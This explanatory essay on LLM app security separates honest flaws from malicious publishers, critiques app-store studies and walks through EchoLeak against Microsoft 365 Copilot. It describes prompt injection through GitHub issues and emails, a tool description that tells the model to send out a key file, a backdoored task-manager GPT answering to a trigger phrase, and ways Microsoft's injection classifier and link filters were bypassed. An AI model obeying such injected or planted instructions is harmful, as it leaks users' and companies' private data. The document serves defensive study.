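# Vulnerable LLM apps and malicious LLM apps: how they differ and where they overlap

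## What an LLM app is, and what separates a flaw from malice

An LLM app is software that a vendor or a third party builds on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that takes in text and produces text in reply. Examples include a shop's chatbot that answers questions about its products, and an agent, which is a language model that uses tools to do things such as run commands, read files or send email. The app's publisher is whoever releases it under their own name. Users usually get the app from a registry, which may be an app store, a marketplace or an index of links.

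Some LLM apps harm their users because an attacker exploited an honest publisher's mistake, and others because the publisher built them to do harm. A flawed app should be repaired, while a malicious one should be removed and its publisher no longer trusted. The same distinction applies to ordinary software. Some cases are harder to classify: an intruder can take over an honest publisher's app, a publisher can make a trusted app malicious through an update, or a publisher can plant a flaw on purpose and later call it an accident.

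### Parts and forms

Most LLM apps use some combination of five parts. Instructions are text in ordinary language that tells the model how to behave. Knowledge files are documents the model can consult. Connected services are outside systems, such as a mailbox or a database, that the model can query or change. Scripts are conventional program code, and permissions determine which files, accounts and network connections the app may use.

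The instructions are the unusual part of an LLM app, and they are hard to check. To establish that they stay within the app's stated purpose, a reviewer would need a precise statement of that purpose. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the short description a publisher writes is not precise.

*LLM App Store Analysis* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "LLM app" for programs that were designed around a language model from the start and run on a platform such as OpenAI's GPT Store. That definition worked when most LLM apps were custom chatbots. Newer apps often run on the user's own machine, so a wider definition that includes them is more useful now.

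A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a publisher sets up for one purpose without writing code. According to OpenAI's help page *GPTs in ChatGPT*, it can hold instructions, uploaded knowledge files, built-in capabilities such as web search, and links to outside services. Publishers cannot read users' conversations with their GPTs, but parts of what a user types may go to a linked service, and OpenAI does not audit what that service does with them. A custom GPT meant to harvest data would therefore probably do it through such a link. OpenAI has set December 11, 2026 as the standard retirement date for custom GPTs and is moving publishers to plugins, which can bundle connected services with skills, according to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*.

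OpenAI's help page uses "assistant" to mean a developer's own product with a model inside it, such as a support bot on a company's website. The developer writes the surrounding code and decides what data and tools the model gets.

A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to do a particular task. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and later released it as an open standard. According to Li and colleagues, skills load in stages. At startup, the agent loads only each skill's name and description. When the model selects a skill as relevant to the user's request, it loads the full instructions, then any other files or scripts they call for. Only a script's output enters the model's context, never its source code.

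An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in late 2024. The server may contain no language model, but it counts as an LLM app because a model reads the names and descriptions of its tools and acts on them. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a survey of the protocol and its security, Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) set up a genuine server for the code-hosting site GitHub beside an impostor with its name reversed. The AI application chose between the two using only names and descriptions, without checking who had published them.

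Users tend to grant a skill more permissions than they approve. Li and colleagues define A as all the actions open to the agent, and D as the subset of A that a skill's description and optional fields declare. The user reads D and approves the skill, which then gets all of A and keeps it in every later session without a fresh approval. Every installed skill, benign or malicious, can therefore take actions in A that are outside D. The approval also attaches to the skill's identity rather than to a particular version, so anyone who later changes the instructions inherits it.

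How much damage a skill could do depends partly on which software runs it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applies an optional field in which a skill lists the tools it may use. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for developers who build their own agents, does not read that field.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives its publisher's instructions, the user's request and the documents it reads as text, with no firm barrier between them. Prompt injection exploits this. It is text in material an app reads that the model follows as if it were a legitimate instruction.

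Li and colleagues compare the situation with databases, which once had a similar weakness. Programmers dealt with it by sending the query and the user input through separate channels, so that input cannot be run as part of the command. Skills have no such separation, and MCP has only part of it. The model calls MCP tools with defined parameters, but the text a tool returns can still carry instructions.

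Hou and colleagues built a small example server that lists the open issues (bug reports and comments) of a public GitHub project. One issue contained a sentence telling the reader to open a private project and include its files. The user asked only for the public list, but the agent fetched the private files too. The server's code contained nothing malicious, and the attacker only had to post on a public page. The example shows that the attack can work, but Hou and colleagues left measuring its success rate to later research. Security researchers use the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks like this, where the instruction arrives through outside content. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of MCP security, concludes more generally that "what the model understands can be as dangerous as what the code executes".

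Whether an injected instruction makes an app vulnerable or malicious depends on who wrote it. An honest app that a stranger's comment can steer has a vulnerability, while an app whose publisher hides the instruction in its own tool's description is malicious. Hou and colleagues call the publisher's version tool poisoning. Their example is a tool that adds two numbers correctly, but its description also contains an instruction for the model to read a key file and send it to an outside address. A malicious skill hardly needs this trick, because the model already receives its publisher's instructions as legitimate ones.

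### One email assistant, four threat models

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make an app do what its publisher and users did not authorise. A vulnerable app has a flaw that an attacker can exploit, but its publisher means no harm. The publisher of a malicious app intends it to harm its users or others. A compromised app comes from an honest publisher, but an outsider has added harmful features. A deliberate flaw is a vulnerability that the publisher plants to gain access or to disguise malicious intent.

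A vulnerable app and a malicious one can cause the same harm. For example, a hypothetical email assistant has permission to read and send mail so that it can summarise an inbox and draft replies. Whether the assistant is vulnerable or malicious, private mail can end up with someone who shouldn't read it.

Suppose the publisher is honest but lets the assistant send mail to unfamiliar addresses without the user's confirmation. An outsider sends the user a message containing an injected instruction to forward recent mail. The assistant reads the message while preparing a summary and forwards the mail. The publisher can fix this by requiring confirmation, and users can keep using the product.

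Now suppose the publisher wanted the mail all along, and the assistant's code secretly sends a copy of every message to the publisher's server. This requires no outside attacker, and a patch makes little sense because the publisher would have to write it.

In the takeover, the publisher is again honest. An intruder steals the password to the account that releases updates and ships a new version with the same hidden copying. Users receive it from a source they have good reason to trust. The bad version has to be removed and the publisher has to shut the intruder out, but users can then reasonably install a clean release from the same publisher.

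To plant the flaw, the publisher leaves out the confirmation step on purpose, waits, and then sends chosen users a message containing the injected instruction, or tells an accomplice how to do it. If a researcher finds the flaw first, the publisher apologises and issues a patch, and to outsiders the case looks just like the honest mistake.

A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what the attacker controls, who is harmed, and what everyone else trusts. The table gives the threat model for each version.

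| | Who the attacker is | What the attacker controls | Is a further exploit necessary? | Who suffers harm | Patch or removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable app | An outsider | Material the app reads, or some other input, but not the app | Yes | Users, and people whose data the app can reach | Patch |
| Malicious app | The publisher | The app and all its updates | No | Users, or others whom the publisher targets | Removal |
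| Compromised app | An outsider who has got into the release process or a component | One or more versions of the app | No, once a user runs a bad version | Users, and the publisher's reputation | Removal of the bad versions, then a clean release |
| Deliberate flaw | The publisher, or someone the publisher tells | The app, and later the input that sets off the flaw | Yes | Users whom the attacker picks, and anyone else if a stranger finds the flaw | A patch closes the hole, but only removal deals with the publisher |

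An investigator cannot distinguish all four by reading the code alone. The honest mistake and the planted flaw may be the same missing check, and the malicious assistant and the hijacked one may contain the same copying routine. The investigator also has to find out who put the code there and why.

Phone apps raise the same difficulty. In its *Threat report on application stores*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) treats malicious updates as a single technique, whether the developer chose to add the harmful code or an attacker broke into the developer's systems and inserted it. This grouping makes sense for a store that has to stop the update, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether the developer may publish again.

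Two other routes in the NCSC's list are clearly cases of compromise. An honest developer may build in a harmful third-party component, or infected development tools may add code without the developer's knowledge. An app is harder to classify when an attacker buys it after it has become popular. The buyer becomes the publisher, so the app is malicious from the first harmful update, although the previous owner, who earned the users' trust, may have done nothing wrong.

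Labels therefore fit a particular version of an app better than they fit its name. Hou and colleagues use the cryptocurrency term "rug pull" for an MCP server that works as advertised until its own maintainer alters it. Their sample server is slightly different. It returns honest headlines on its first run and slanted ones afterwards, but the harmful code is there from the beginning, so its imagined publisher always meant harm. Review before publication offers limited protection against later changes. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, for example, eligible changes to a public plugin's MCP server go live when they pass automated checks.

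### Where existing threat models draw the line

The survey by Hou and colleagues sorts sixteen threats to MCP under four "attacker types". Malicious developers account for seven, malicious users for four and external attackers for two. The remaining three are general security flaws. The survey also records whether each threat enters during creation, deployment, operation or maintenance, because Hou and colleagues want defences to start where a threat enters. A poisoned tool, for example, enters when its developer writes it but does damage only when somebody uses it.

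The survey is right to separate malicious developers from outside attackers, a distinction that matches the one between malicious and compromised apps fairly well. Flaws fit less neatly because they aren't a type of attacker. The survey's group for them covers only outdated versions with known vulnerabilities, access rights that outlast an update, and settings that drift from a safe baseline. It classifies incidents involving other honest mistakes by who exploited the weakness, not by the weakness itself. Keys in an unprotected settings file are listed under malicious users, as credential theft, and the GitHub issue with the injected sentence is listed under external attackers.

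Backdoors, which are hidden ways into a program, are harder to classify. Hou and colleagues list them under malicious developers but also trace them to tampered dependencies, the outside code a server relies on. In their sample code, they attribute the hidden command to a tampered dependency in a comment but call the server malicious in the caption. The server is a compromised app if an outsider tampered with the dependency, but if the publisher wrote the hidden command and left it dormant until someone supplied the trigger, it is closer to a deliberate flaw.

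In their threat model for skills, Li and colleagues treat an attacker who publishes their own skill the same as one who takes over a legitimate author's account, and say both gain the same control over the skill. The difference doesn't matter for designing a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that limits what a program can reach, but anyone deciding whether to ban a publisher needs to know whether the publisher was the attacker.

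### Intent, behaviour, capacity and misuse

People call apps malicious on several different grounds, and only one of them concerns what the publisher meant.

Researchers can observe an app's behaviour, and much of the work on malicious apps looks for undocumented behaviour, meaning anything an app does that its public description gives no reason to expect. This sign of malice is useful, but it can produce both false positives and false negatives. An honest publisher may collect error reports and forget to mention it in the description. An app whose description openly offers help with writing scam emails does what it advertises, but its publisher still means harm to others.

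Capacity for harm is what an app could do with its permissions, roughly the set A in Li and colleagues' notation. The email assistant has the same capacity in all four versions of the story, because any program that manages mail must be able to read and send it. Researchers can measure capacity across a whole registry, but a high figure indicates how bad an attack could be and is little evidence that anyone plans one.

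Misuse starts with the user. In one of the survey's examples, a user tells an agent to read database credentials from a settings file, query the customer table and save the results in a public folder. Each tool works as its developer intended. The publisher may be at fault for allowing this sequence without a check, and one could perhaps call that a vulnerability, but it does not make the publisher malicious. Definitions in the literature do not always make these distinctions. The 2024 framework by Hou and colleagues, as Zhao and colleagues summarise it, lists misleading descriptions, collection of sensitive data and harmful content together.

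### Why intent has to be inferred

Publishers who mean harm rarely admit it, and publishers who blundered will deny malice too. A denial is therefore worth little, and anyone who labels an app malicious is drawing an inference from other evidence. The odds form of Bayes' rule sets out how that inference should go:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of malice are the probability that an app is malicious divided by the probability that it is not. The prior odds describe the position before a given piece of evidence comes in, and the posterior odds the position after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding that evidence if the app is malicious, divided by the probability of finding it if the app is not. With M for "malicious" and E for the evidence:

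P(M | E) / P(not M | E) = [P(M) / P(not M)] × [P(E | M) / P(E | not M)]

This follows from writing Bayes' rule for M and for not M, then dividing the first by the second. The overall probability of the evidence cancels, so nobody has to estimate it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 in 20 email assistants in a registry is malicious, so the prior odds of malice are 1 to 19. A researcher finds that one assistant sends copies of mail to an address its description never mentions. Suppose 60% of malicious assistants do this, and 3% of the others do, some because of a forgotten debugging feature and some because an intruder has taken them over. The likelihood ratio is 60/3, or 20, which raises the odds to 20 to 19, a probability of about 51%. The researcher then finds that the code disguises the address. If, among assistants that copy mail this way, disguise is ten times as common in the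 malicious ones, the odds rise to 200 to 19, a probability of about 91%.

The condition "among assistants that copy mail in this way" avoids double-counting two signs that usually occur together. The result also depends on the starting probability. In a registry where only 1 assistant in 1,000 is malicious, the same two findings would leave the probability of malice at about 17%.

Some facts that sound alarming barely change the odds. Permission to read and send mail has a likelihood ratio of about 1, since honest email assistants need it as much as malicious ones do. The copying routine also has a ratio near 1 when the alternative explanation is a takeover, because a dishonest publisher and an intruder would write much the same code. The routine is good evidence that somebody meant harm, but records of who uploaded the release, and from which account and location, are better evidence of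 who it was.

Planted flaws are probably the hardest case. A publisher who deliberately imitates a common programming mistake leaves the same kind of evidence as an honest one who makes it. This pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1, and further study of the code may never change it. An investigator would need evidence from outside the code, such as messages in which the publisher discusses the flaw, or an attack by someone who could have learned of it only from the publisher.

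## The 2024 app store study that gave 616 apps two different labels

Hou, Zhao and Wang (2024), in *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores*, collected data on 786,036 custom chatbots from six app stores and tried to sort them by the danger they posed. They found 616 that would help with tasks such as writing malware or phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or money. In 2024 they called these "LLM apps with exploitable vulnerabilities". In a revised version, published under the same title at the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, they called them "LLM apps with backdoors" and described such apps as "intentionally designed" to be exploitable.

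Unlike a backdoor, which is deliberate, a vulnerability can be an honest mistake. The study based both labels on the same tests, which could not establish either label.

### Three layers and one broad label

The 2024 framework has three layers. "Abusive potential" covers warning signs that are not definite evidence, such as a public description that does not match the app's instructions. "Malicious intent" covers apps that publishers design to harm users. "Exploitable vulnerabilities" covers apps with malicious knowledge files or flaws that an attacker could use against people well beyond the app's own users.

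Hou and colleagues distinguish a vulnerable app, typically "a well-intentioned app" with security weaknesses, from a malicious app, which its maker designs to cause harm. They also name two overlaps, which correspond to two of the four threat models, the compromised app and the deliberate flaw.

After making these distinctions, the paper uses the label "LLM apps with exploitable vulnerability" for malicious apps as well, "for convenience". Readers therefore cannot tell from the count of vulnerable apps how many had honest publishers, and the paper never divides the 616 apps that way.

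### What the researchers could see

Hou and colleagues judged what an app's publisher wanted mainly from the app's instructions, which they call its "source code". Most publishers keep these private, though some stores let publishers share them. For the GPT Store, the researchers had to extract them by questioning the apps. They obtained instructions for 57,317 apps, about 7% of the total.

| Store | Apps collected | Apps with instructions | Share of those flagged for "malicious intent" |
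|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Store | 663,119 | 22,961 | 3.19% |
| FlowGPT | 34,345 | 24,983 | 54.28% |
| Poe | 16,544 | 6,063 | 20.32% |
| Coze | 51,918 | 1,491 | 0% |
| Cici | 13,060 | 0 | Not testable |
| Character.AI | 7,050 | 1,819 | 25.78% |
| All six | 786,036 | 57,317 | 27.91% |

The apps with instructions are a poor sample of the whole. FlowGPT supplied about 4% of the apps but 44% of the instructions, because its publishers often share them. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the high rate for Character.AI is partly due to how they found its apps. That store does not list all its apps, so they searched for 232 keywords from their own dictionary of toxic terms.

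### Harmful content as a stand-in for intent

The researchers ran two detectors on the apps' instructions. The first was Llama3-8B, a small language model from Meta, which scored each app from 0 to 1 in fourteen categories of harmful content. The researchers flagged an app if its scores added up to at least 0.6. The second was a dictionary of 31,783 toxic words in eight languages, which flagged apps whose instructions contained two or more of them. The language model flagged 23,505 apps and the dictionary flagged 23,985. Both flagged 15,996 apps, the study's main figure for malicious intent, and at least one flagged 31,494.

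The detectors looked for harmful content, which is only loosely related to intent. The fourteen categories include hate and extremism, but also profanity, gambling, politics and sex. Among the fifteen most frequent trigger words were "fight" (5,039 apps), "love" (3,680) and "power" (2,668), all of which could easily appear in an adventure story with a romance in it. Hou and colleagues filtered out some common words that tended to appear alone, and used the language model to rule out harmless phrases, such as an instruction not to produce violent content. The apps they caught were still mostly sexual, violent or profane, and a publisher can write a sexual or violent role-play without wanting to harm its users.

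FlowGPT allows adult content as long as the publisher tags it. Hou and colleagues had instructions for 11,462 apps with that tag, and their analysis flagged 77.86% of them, or roughly 8,900. If they applied the same two-detector rule there, more than half of the 15,996 "malicious" apps were adult apps whose publishers had labelled them as the store required, which is close to the opposite of hiding their intent. Hou and colleagues instead took the 77.86% as a sign that there are many more malicious apps among those whose instructions nobody can read.

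In the 2025 version, Hou and colleagues checked a sample of 374 results and found 92.51% of them correct. On its own, the language model wrongly flagged 12.43% of harmless apps, and the dictionary wrongly flagged 14.29%. These numbers are respectable for a content filter, but confirming that an instruction is sexual or violent doesn't establish the publisher's purpose, which the check did not test.

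Shen, Shen and colleagues used a narrower criterion in *GPTRACKER*, a study from the same 2025 conference. They looked for GPTs that openly broke OpenAI's policies in their names, descriptions or suggested opening questions. A language model scored the apps and people reviewed the results. Shen and colleagues found 2,051 such GPTs among 755,297, or about 0.27%, compared with the 3.19% that Hou and colleagues reported for the GPT Store. Some of the gap must come from apps that look innocent until one reads their instructions, and some probably comes from Hou and colleagues' looser definition. Shen and colleagues also count pornography, however, so their figure is not a pure measure of malice either.

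### Weak signs: mismatches, data collection and bad domains

A mismatch between an app's description and its instructions to the model is a more direct sign of deception. Two apps had mismatches that are hard to explain innocently. One, on FlowGPT, had a vague, friendly description, but its instructions required it to accept dangerous requests, including requests for ransomware. Another was advertised as "the most secure AI source", but its instructions contained complete virus code.

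In 2024, Hou and colleagues had a language model compare the descriptions and instructions of 42,892 apps, and 35.31% scored below their threshold for consistency. The usual reasons were missing information and details that did not match, and relatively few cases were classed as malicious. The 2025 version of the study puts the share at 34.6% of 44,549 apps and adds the example of an app called "Book Summary" whose entire instruction was the word "hello". Hou and colleagues attributed such cases to oversight, inexperience or people trying out the tools.

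The study also reports harmful content in 57.38% of the mismatched apps in the 2024 data and gives this as a reason to look closely at mismatches. Across all apps with instructions, both detectors flagged 28% and at least one flagged 55%. If the 57.38% counts apps that both detectors flagged, mismatched apps are about twice as likely as apps overall to contain harmful content. If it counts apps that at least one flagged, they are only slightly more likely to, and a mismatch is of almost no use to an investigator.

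The data-collection check shows how an automated test can wrongly flag legitimate services. Hou and colleagues compared the kinds of data named in the technical descriptions of linked services with those declared in privacy policies, and concluded that 29.27% of the service connections collected too much data. Their list of the ten worst includes the developer site of the US National Park Service, the medical research index PubMed and the Greek government's open data portal. These services are unlikely to be stealing data. The test probably picked up terms such as "latitude" or "document", which name information a service needs to answer a query.

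The researchers also tested whether a publisher's web domain predicts a harmful app. They extracted 7,623 valid domains from publishers' names, nearly all in the GPT Store, and checked them with VirusTotal, which combines results from many security scanners. VirusTotal marked 677 as malicious or suspicious, while Google's Safe Browsing service marked every domain as clean. Of the 4,264 apps released by publishers using those 677 domains, only 106 (2.49%) showed malicious intent by the study's measure. Hou and colleagues concluded that a domain's reputation alone is an unreliable guide to whether an app is malicious.

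That conclusion may be too strong, because dividing by all 4,264 apps treats every app that nobody could check as harmless. The detectors worked on instructions, which the researchers had for only 3.46% of the apps they collected from the GPT Store. At that rate, they could have checked about 150 of the 4,264 apps, and 106 hits out of 150 would make a bad domain a very good warning sign. They may have obtained instructions for more of this group, so the true rate is hard to know.

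Shen and colleagues connected 446 GPTs to 50 domains that VirusTotal flagged, 33 for phishing and 28 for malware, with some flagged for both. Several of these GPTs posed as legitimate services, such as new trading platforms. An app that poses as a trading service and leads users to a phishing site gives much better evidence of intent than a list of rude words.

### How 616 apps came to count as vulnerable

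For the last layer, Hou and colleagues took the 31,494 apps that at least one detector had flagged and searched them for 232 keywords linked to five activities: writing malware, phishing, stealing data, spreading disinformation and launching denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops responding. They wrote five prompts for each activity and repeated a prompt up to three times if the app refused.

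The prompts were ordinary requests, such as one for a phishing email that appeared to come from a company's IT department. The researchers avoided jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safety training. To score the answers, they used software tools to check the code for errors, asked volunteers whether the text was believable, and ran the malware in a sealed environment to see whether it did anything harmful.

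The result was 616 apps: 198 for malware, 172 for denial of service, 171 for disinformation, 47 for data theft and 28 for phishing. Because these figures add up to 616, each app seems to be listed under only one heading, even if it could do more. All ten apps in a published sample complied with at least some of the phishing requests, so surely more than 28 of the 616 would write a phishing email.

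This test measures how readily an app assists misuse. The email assistant's vulnerability was different because it let an outsider access a user's private mail. In the test, the app's own user typed the request, received text or code, and gained no access to anyone else's account or data. Any victim would be a third party who later received the phishing email or ran the malware.

Such answers could still count as a vulnerability if the publisher had tried to block them and the user had found a way past the block. But the researchers chose plain requests to avoid having to bypass any block. Some prompts asked for "an example", to test whether apps that present themselves as cyber defence experts would provide harmful material. A security tutor that shows a trainee a sample phishing email may be doing what its publisher intended, for a good reason.

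### The missing comparison with the plain model

An app might comply with a harmful request because its publisher told it to. The publisher might also have accidentally weakened the model's safeguards with a badly worded instruction. Or the underlying model might have complied regardless of the publisher's instructions.

The obvious way to separate the last possibility from the others is to send the same prompts to the same model without the app's instructions. What matters for judging the app is the difference between two rates:

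effect of the app = P(complies | app) − P(complies | plain model)

In a hypothetical case, an app writes the phishing email 80% of the time. If the plain model writes it 78% of the time, the app's instructions made little difference, and the answer is almost worthless as evidence about the publisher. If the plain model writes it 5% of the time, something in the app has changed the model's behaviour, and an investigator should find out what.

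Hou and colleagues report no such comparison in either version. They also did not test the prompts on apps that neither detector had flagged, a test that would have shown whether the 616 were unusual.

Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, did compare apps with plain models. They tested 782 custom GPTs with direct requests about romance, cybersecurity and academic work, and 58.7% gave at least one answer that broke OpenAI's usage policies. They compared these results with those of the underlying models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and found that most violations came from the model. Customisation tended to amplify what the model already did and seldom created a new kind of failure.

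Rodriguez and colleagues use the term "attribution uncertainty" because an outside tester sees only a chatbot's answer and can't tell whether a bad one came from the model, the publisher's instructions or uploaded files. Their result does not transfer directly to the 616 apps, because they used different prompts and a single store, and the policies they tested forbid things like romantic companionship and ghostwritten essays as well as malware. Still, it gives good reason to consider the underlying model as a possible cause whenever a custom chatbot answers a question it should refuse.

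Unlike most outside testers, Hou and colleagues had the instructions of all 616 apps. They could have separated apps instructed to comply with dangerous requests, as the FlowGPT app was, from apps with no instructions about such requests. This would not have settled every case, but readers would have learned far more about the publishers than they can from a single total.

### From "exploitable vulnerability" to "backdoor"

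The 2025 revision keeps the same evidence about the 616 apps, with the same breakdown by activity and the same scores for the ten sample apps. But it drops the passage about well-intentioned apps and the two overlaps. In its place, Hou and colleagues define apps with backdoors as apps that someone intentionally designed with weaknesses for attackers to use.

This excludes honest mistakes from the category by definition. It also assumes more than the earlier steps can support. The introduction to the 2025 version describes the third layer as apps that the second layer already identified as malicious. But the 616 apps came from the wider pool of 31,494, which the same paper calls only "potentially malicious", and about half of that pool had triggered just one of the two detectors.

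Hou and colleagues built a backdoor themselves to show that it was possible. They published a task manager called "TaskMaster" in the GPT Store with a list of phishing addresses in its knowledge files. Ordinary users saw a task manager, while an accomplice who knew a particular phrase could retrieve the addresses. They made a similar note-taking app on FlowGPT and deleted both apps after the experiment. The researchers did not show that any of the 616 apps had hidden content, a trigger phrase or an accomplice, and anyone who asked those apps the same plain question could get the same kind of answer.

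The study also could not establish who was responsible for another group of apps. Hou and colleagues found 287 apps with "malicious intent" that were visible only inside particular workspaces. These apps were spread across 227 workspaces, 24 of which held two or more. They suggest this points to either intentional misuse or repeated security breaches, which would make the publishers victims.

A short passage on method in the 2025 version addresses the role of the model. Hou and colleagues write that people can use adversarial prompts to misuse apps that were not built with malicious intent, mainly because the underlying models lack sufficient safety training. They treat this as a problem for the platforms and do not explore it in depth. They argue that their own tests revealed weaknesses inherent in the apps because they used regular prompts.

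A model with weak safety training may answer a plain harmful request as readily as a cleverly disguised one, so the use of plain requests does not rule out the model as the cause of the harmful answers. Only a comparison with the model on its own could have done that. The peer reviewers did not mention this missing baseline in their published concerns, which were about false positives, evasion of the detectors and features the study left out, such as web search. Their summary credits the study with identifying "impactful vulnerabilities", although the researchers had just dropped that label.

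The label affects how people respond to an app. Hou and colleagues cite the 616 apps with backdoors in their advice to regulators, as a reason for new laws, regular audits and penalties for violations. Penalties make sense for a publisher who planted a backdoor, but much less for someone whose chatbot inherited a weakness from a model another company trained. Better safety training is the remedy for that weakness.

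The researchers also reported 2,587 potentially problematic apps to the GPT Store, and 1,643 of them (64%) had disappeared by the time they submitted the paper, which suggests that OpenAI took many of the reports seriously. The disappearances are weaker evidence of the publishers' intent, because a store can remove an app for breaking its content rules without deciding what the publisher meant, and some publishers withdraw apps themselves. During the five months of data collection, 5,462 apps vanished from the stores, and Hou and colleagues attributed only 132 of those removals to likely policy violations. The reported group was also much broader than the apps with "malicious intent", since both detectors had flagged only about 730 apps in the GPT Store.

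Shen and colleagues saw a similar response after reporting 1,804 GPTs on September 11, 2024. Two weeks later, OpenAI had removed 1,316 of them. Five publishers then put their GPTs back up. Re-creating an app after the store has removed it seems to be better evidence of a publisher's attitude than the removal itself, though it still doesn't show that the publisher wants to harm users.

### Misuse that starts with loosely drawn boundaries

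*Beyond Jailbreak* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a study for the February 2026 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), explains much of the same behaviour without assuming that anyone meant harm. Conventional software can do only what its developer builds it to do, but a language model can already do almost anything with text, so the publisher of an LLM app mostly has to restrict what it does. Publishers who think their job is to add abilities may forget to do this.

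The researchers formalise the idea as an app's "capability space". In a well-bounded app, the model, working under the publisher's constraints, has a nonzero probability of completing each task the app is for and zero probability of completing any other. Real apps fall short of this in several ways. In a "capability upgrade", a user gets the app to do harmless work outside its intended tasks, such as writing code with a translation tool. In a "capability jailbreak", the user also gets past the model's safety rules. In a "capability downgrade", someone gives the app misleading material so that it does its intended job badly.

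Zhang and colleagues selected the fifty most popular apps on each of four platforms (the GPT Store, Coze, Poe and Baidu's AgentBuilder) and tested 199 of them. They gave each app tasks from twenty categories, such as law, shopping and weather, and recorded a capability upgrade if the app could handle at least fifteen. By this measure, 144 apps (72%) had loose boundaries, including 49 of the 50 from the GPT Store. Under adversarial prompts, 178 apps (89%) completed at least one malicious task.

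Whether a capability upgrade is a vulnerability depends on what the publisher wanted. The social app Rednote added a translation feature in early 2025, and users soon got it to do unrelated tasks. Rednote had not authorised this and paid for the computing, so the upgrade was a vulnerability and Rednote was the victim. But the maker of a free study helper in the GPT Store may not mind if the app also answers questions about the weather.

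The downgrade tests come closest to the usual meaning of a vulnerability. In one example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a résumé, and a screening tool then praises the applicant to the employer. Misleading material like this produced wrong answers in 24% to 36% of 2,790 test cases, depending on the model. Zhang and colleagues ran these tests on six open models rather than on the 199 apps, so the results show that the weakness exists but not how many products have it.

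The result most relevant to the 616 apps is that 17 of the 199 apps carried out malicious tasks in response to plain requests, with no adversarial wording. Thirteen were on Coze, four on Poe and none on AgentBuilder or in the GPT Store. Zhang and colleagues suspected that rules in the apps' instructions had unintentionally disabled the model's refusals. They tested this on their own apps and found that a rule never to refuse a user's request could have that effect. An honest publisher might write such a rule to make a chatbot more obliging, so an instruction that looks incriminating can have an innocent origin.

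They also found that putting explicit limits in an app's instructions helps. Of 11,176 sets of instructions that publishers had made public on AgentBuilder, 43% contained no limits on what the app should do. The researchers built pairs of apps, one with unrestricted instructions and one with explicit limits, and repeated the experiment five times. The limits reduced the number of out-of-scope tasks the apps performed by between 5.3% and 80%. On AgentBuilder the number fell from 15 of 21 types of task to 3, but the same wording worked much less well on Poe with the model Claude 3 Haiku. Publishers therefore have some control over the problem, but how much depends on the underlying model, which someone else trained.

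Zhang and colleagues focused on legitimate apps on regular platforms, so their study assumes good intent, much as the 2025 version of the app store study assumes bad intent. The seventeen apps that complied with plain requests may include some whose publishers removed the refusals on purpose. Popular apps seldom disclose their instructions, and even if readers could see a rule against refusing, they could not tell from it whether the publisher wanted a more helpful chatbot or one that writes malware.

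## EchoLeak: an honest app with an exploitable flaw

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs. An outsider could get Copilot to leak a company's private data by sending one email to an employee. Aim Security, an AI security start-up, found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it that spring, and neither company knows of a customer who lost data. The app store studies could not establish the publishers' intentions, but there is little doubt that Microsoft's were honest.

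### How an email could leak a company's data

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the mail, files and chats that the employee can open and adds relevant passages to the model's prompt. Only staff can use Copilot, but anyone can email them. Ravia's *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025), Aim's own account, shows how an outsider could exploit this.

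In Aim's demonstration, the outsider's email looked like workplace guidance on subjects such as taking leave. When the employee later asked Copilot about one of those subjects, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. The model followed an instruction in the email and put sensitive details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software automatically tried to load the image, which sent the details to the attacker's server.

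Aim called this a "zero-click" attack. The user never had to open the email or click a link, but did have to use Copilot. SecurityWeek's *'EchoLeak' AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that the attack began only when the user asked Copilot about something the email mentioned. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Copilot scans a user's mail in the background, which wrongly suggests that the email's arrival was enough.

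Copilot's ordinary access controls worked, since it read only what the employee was entitled to read. But it did not keep outsiders' text separate from the company's data. A stranger's email should not be able to direct what Copilot does with internal files, yet both ended up in the same prompt. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted input makes a model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. He compares it to a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged program to open files on its behalf.

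The attack did not depend on malicious intent at Microsoft. Copilot's customers might reasonably want it to search mail, follow written instructions and show images. Microsoft had tried to prevent such attacks with a classifier to detect injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links and a list of sites from which Copilot could load images. The email got past the classifier because it read like a message to a colleague. The filter missed one way of writing a link, and a Microsoft service on the approved list would pass requests on to outside servers.

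A publisher could plant a flaw that looks like such an oversight, but Microsoft would gain little from letting strangers steal its customers' mail and files, which it already stores. Similar flaws were also common. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in "a dozen different products". Many companies are much more likely to have made the same kind of mistake than to have all planted it.

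### The repair, the score and the missing victims

Adir Gruss, a cofounder of Aim, told Goldman that Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April and discovered further problems in May. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the final repair to May. Gruss said the whole process took five months, which seems to include the time until Microsoft and Aim disclosed the flaw on June 11. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

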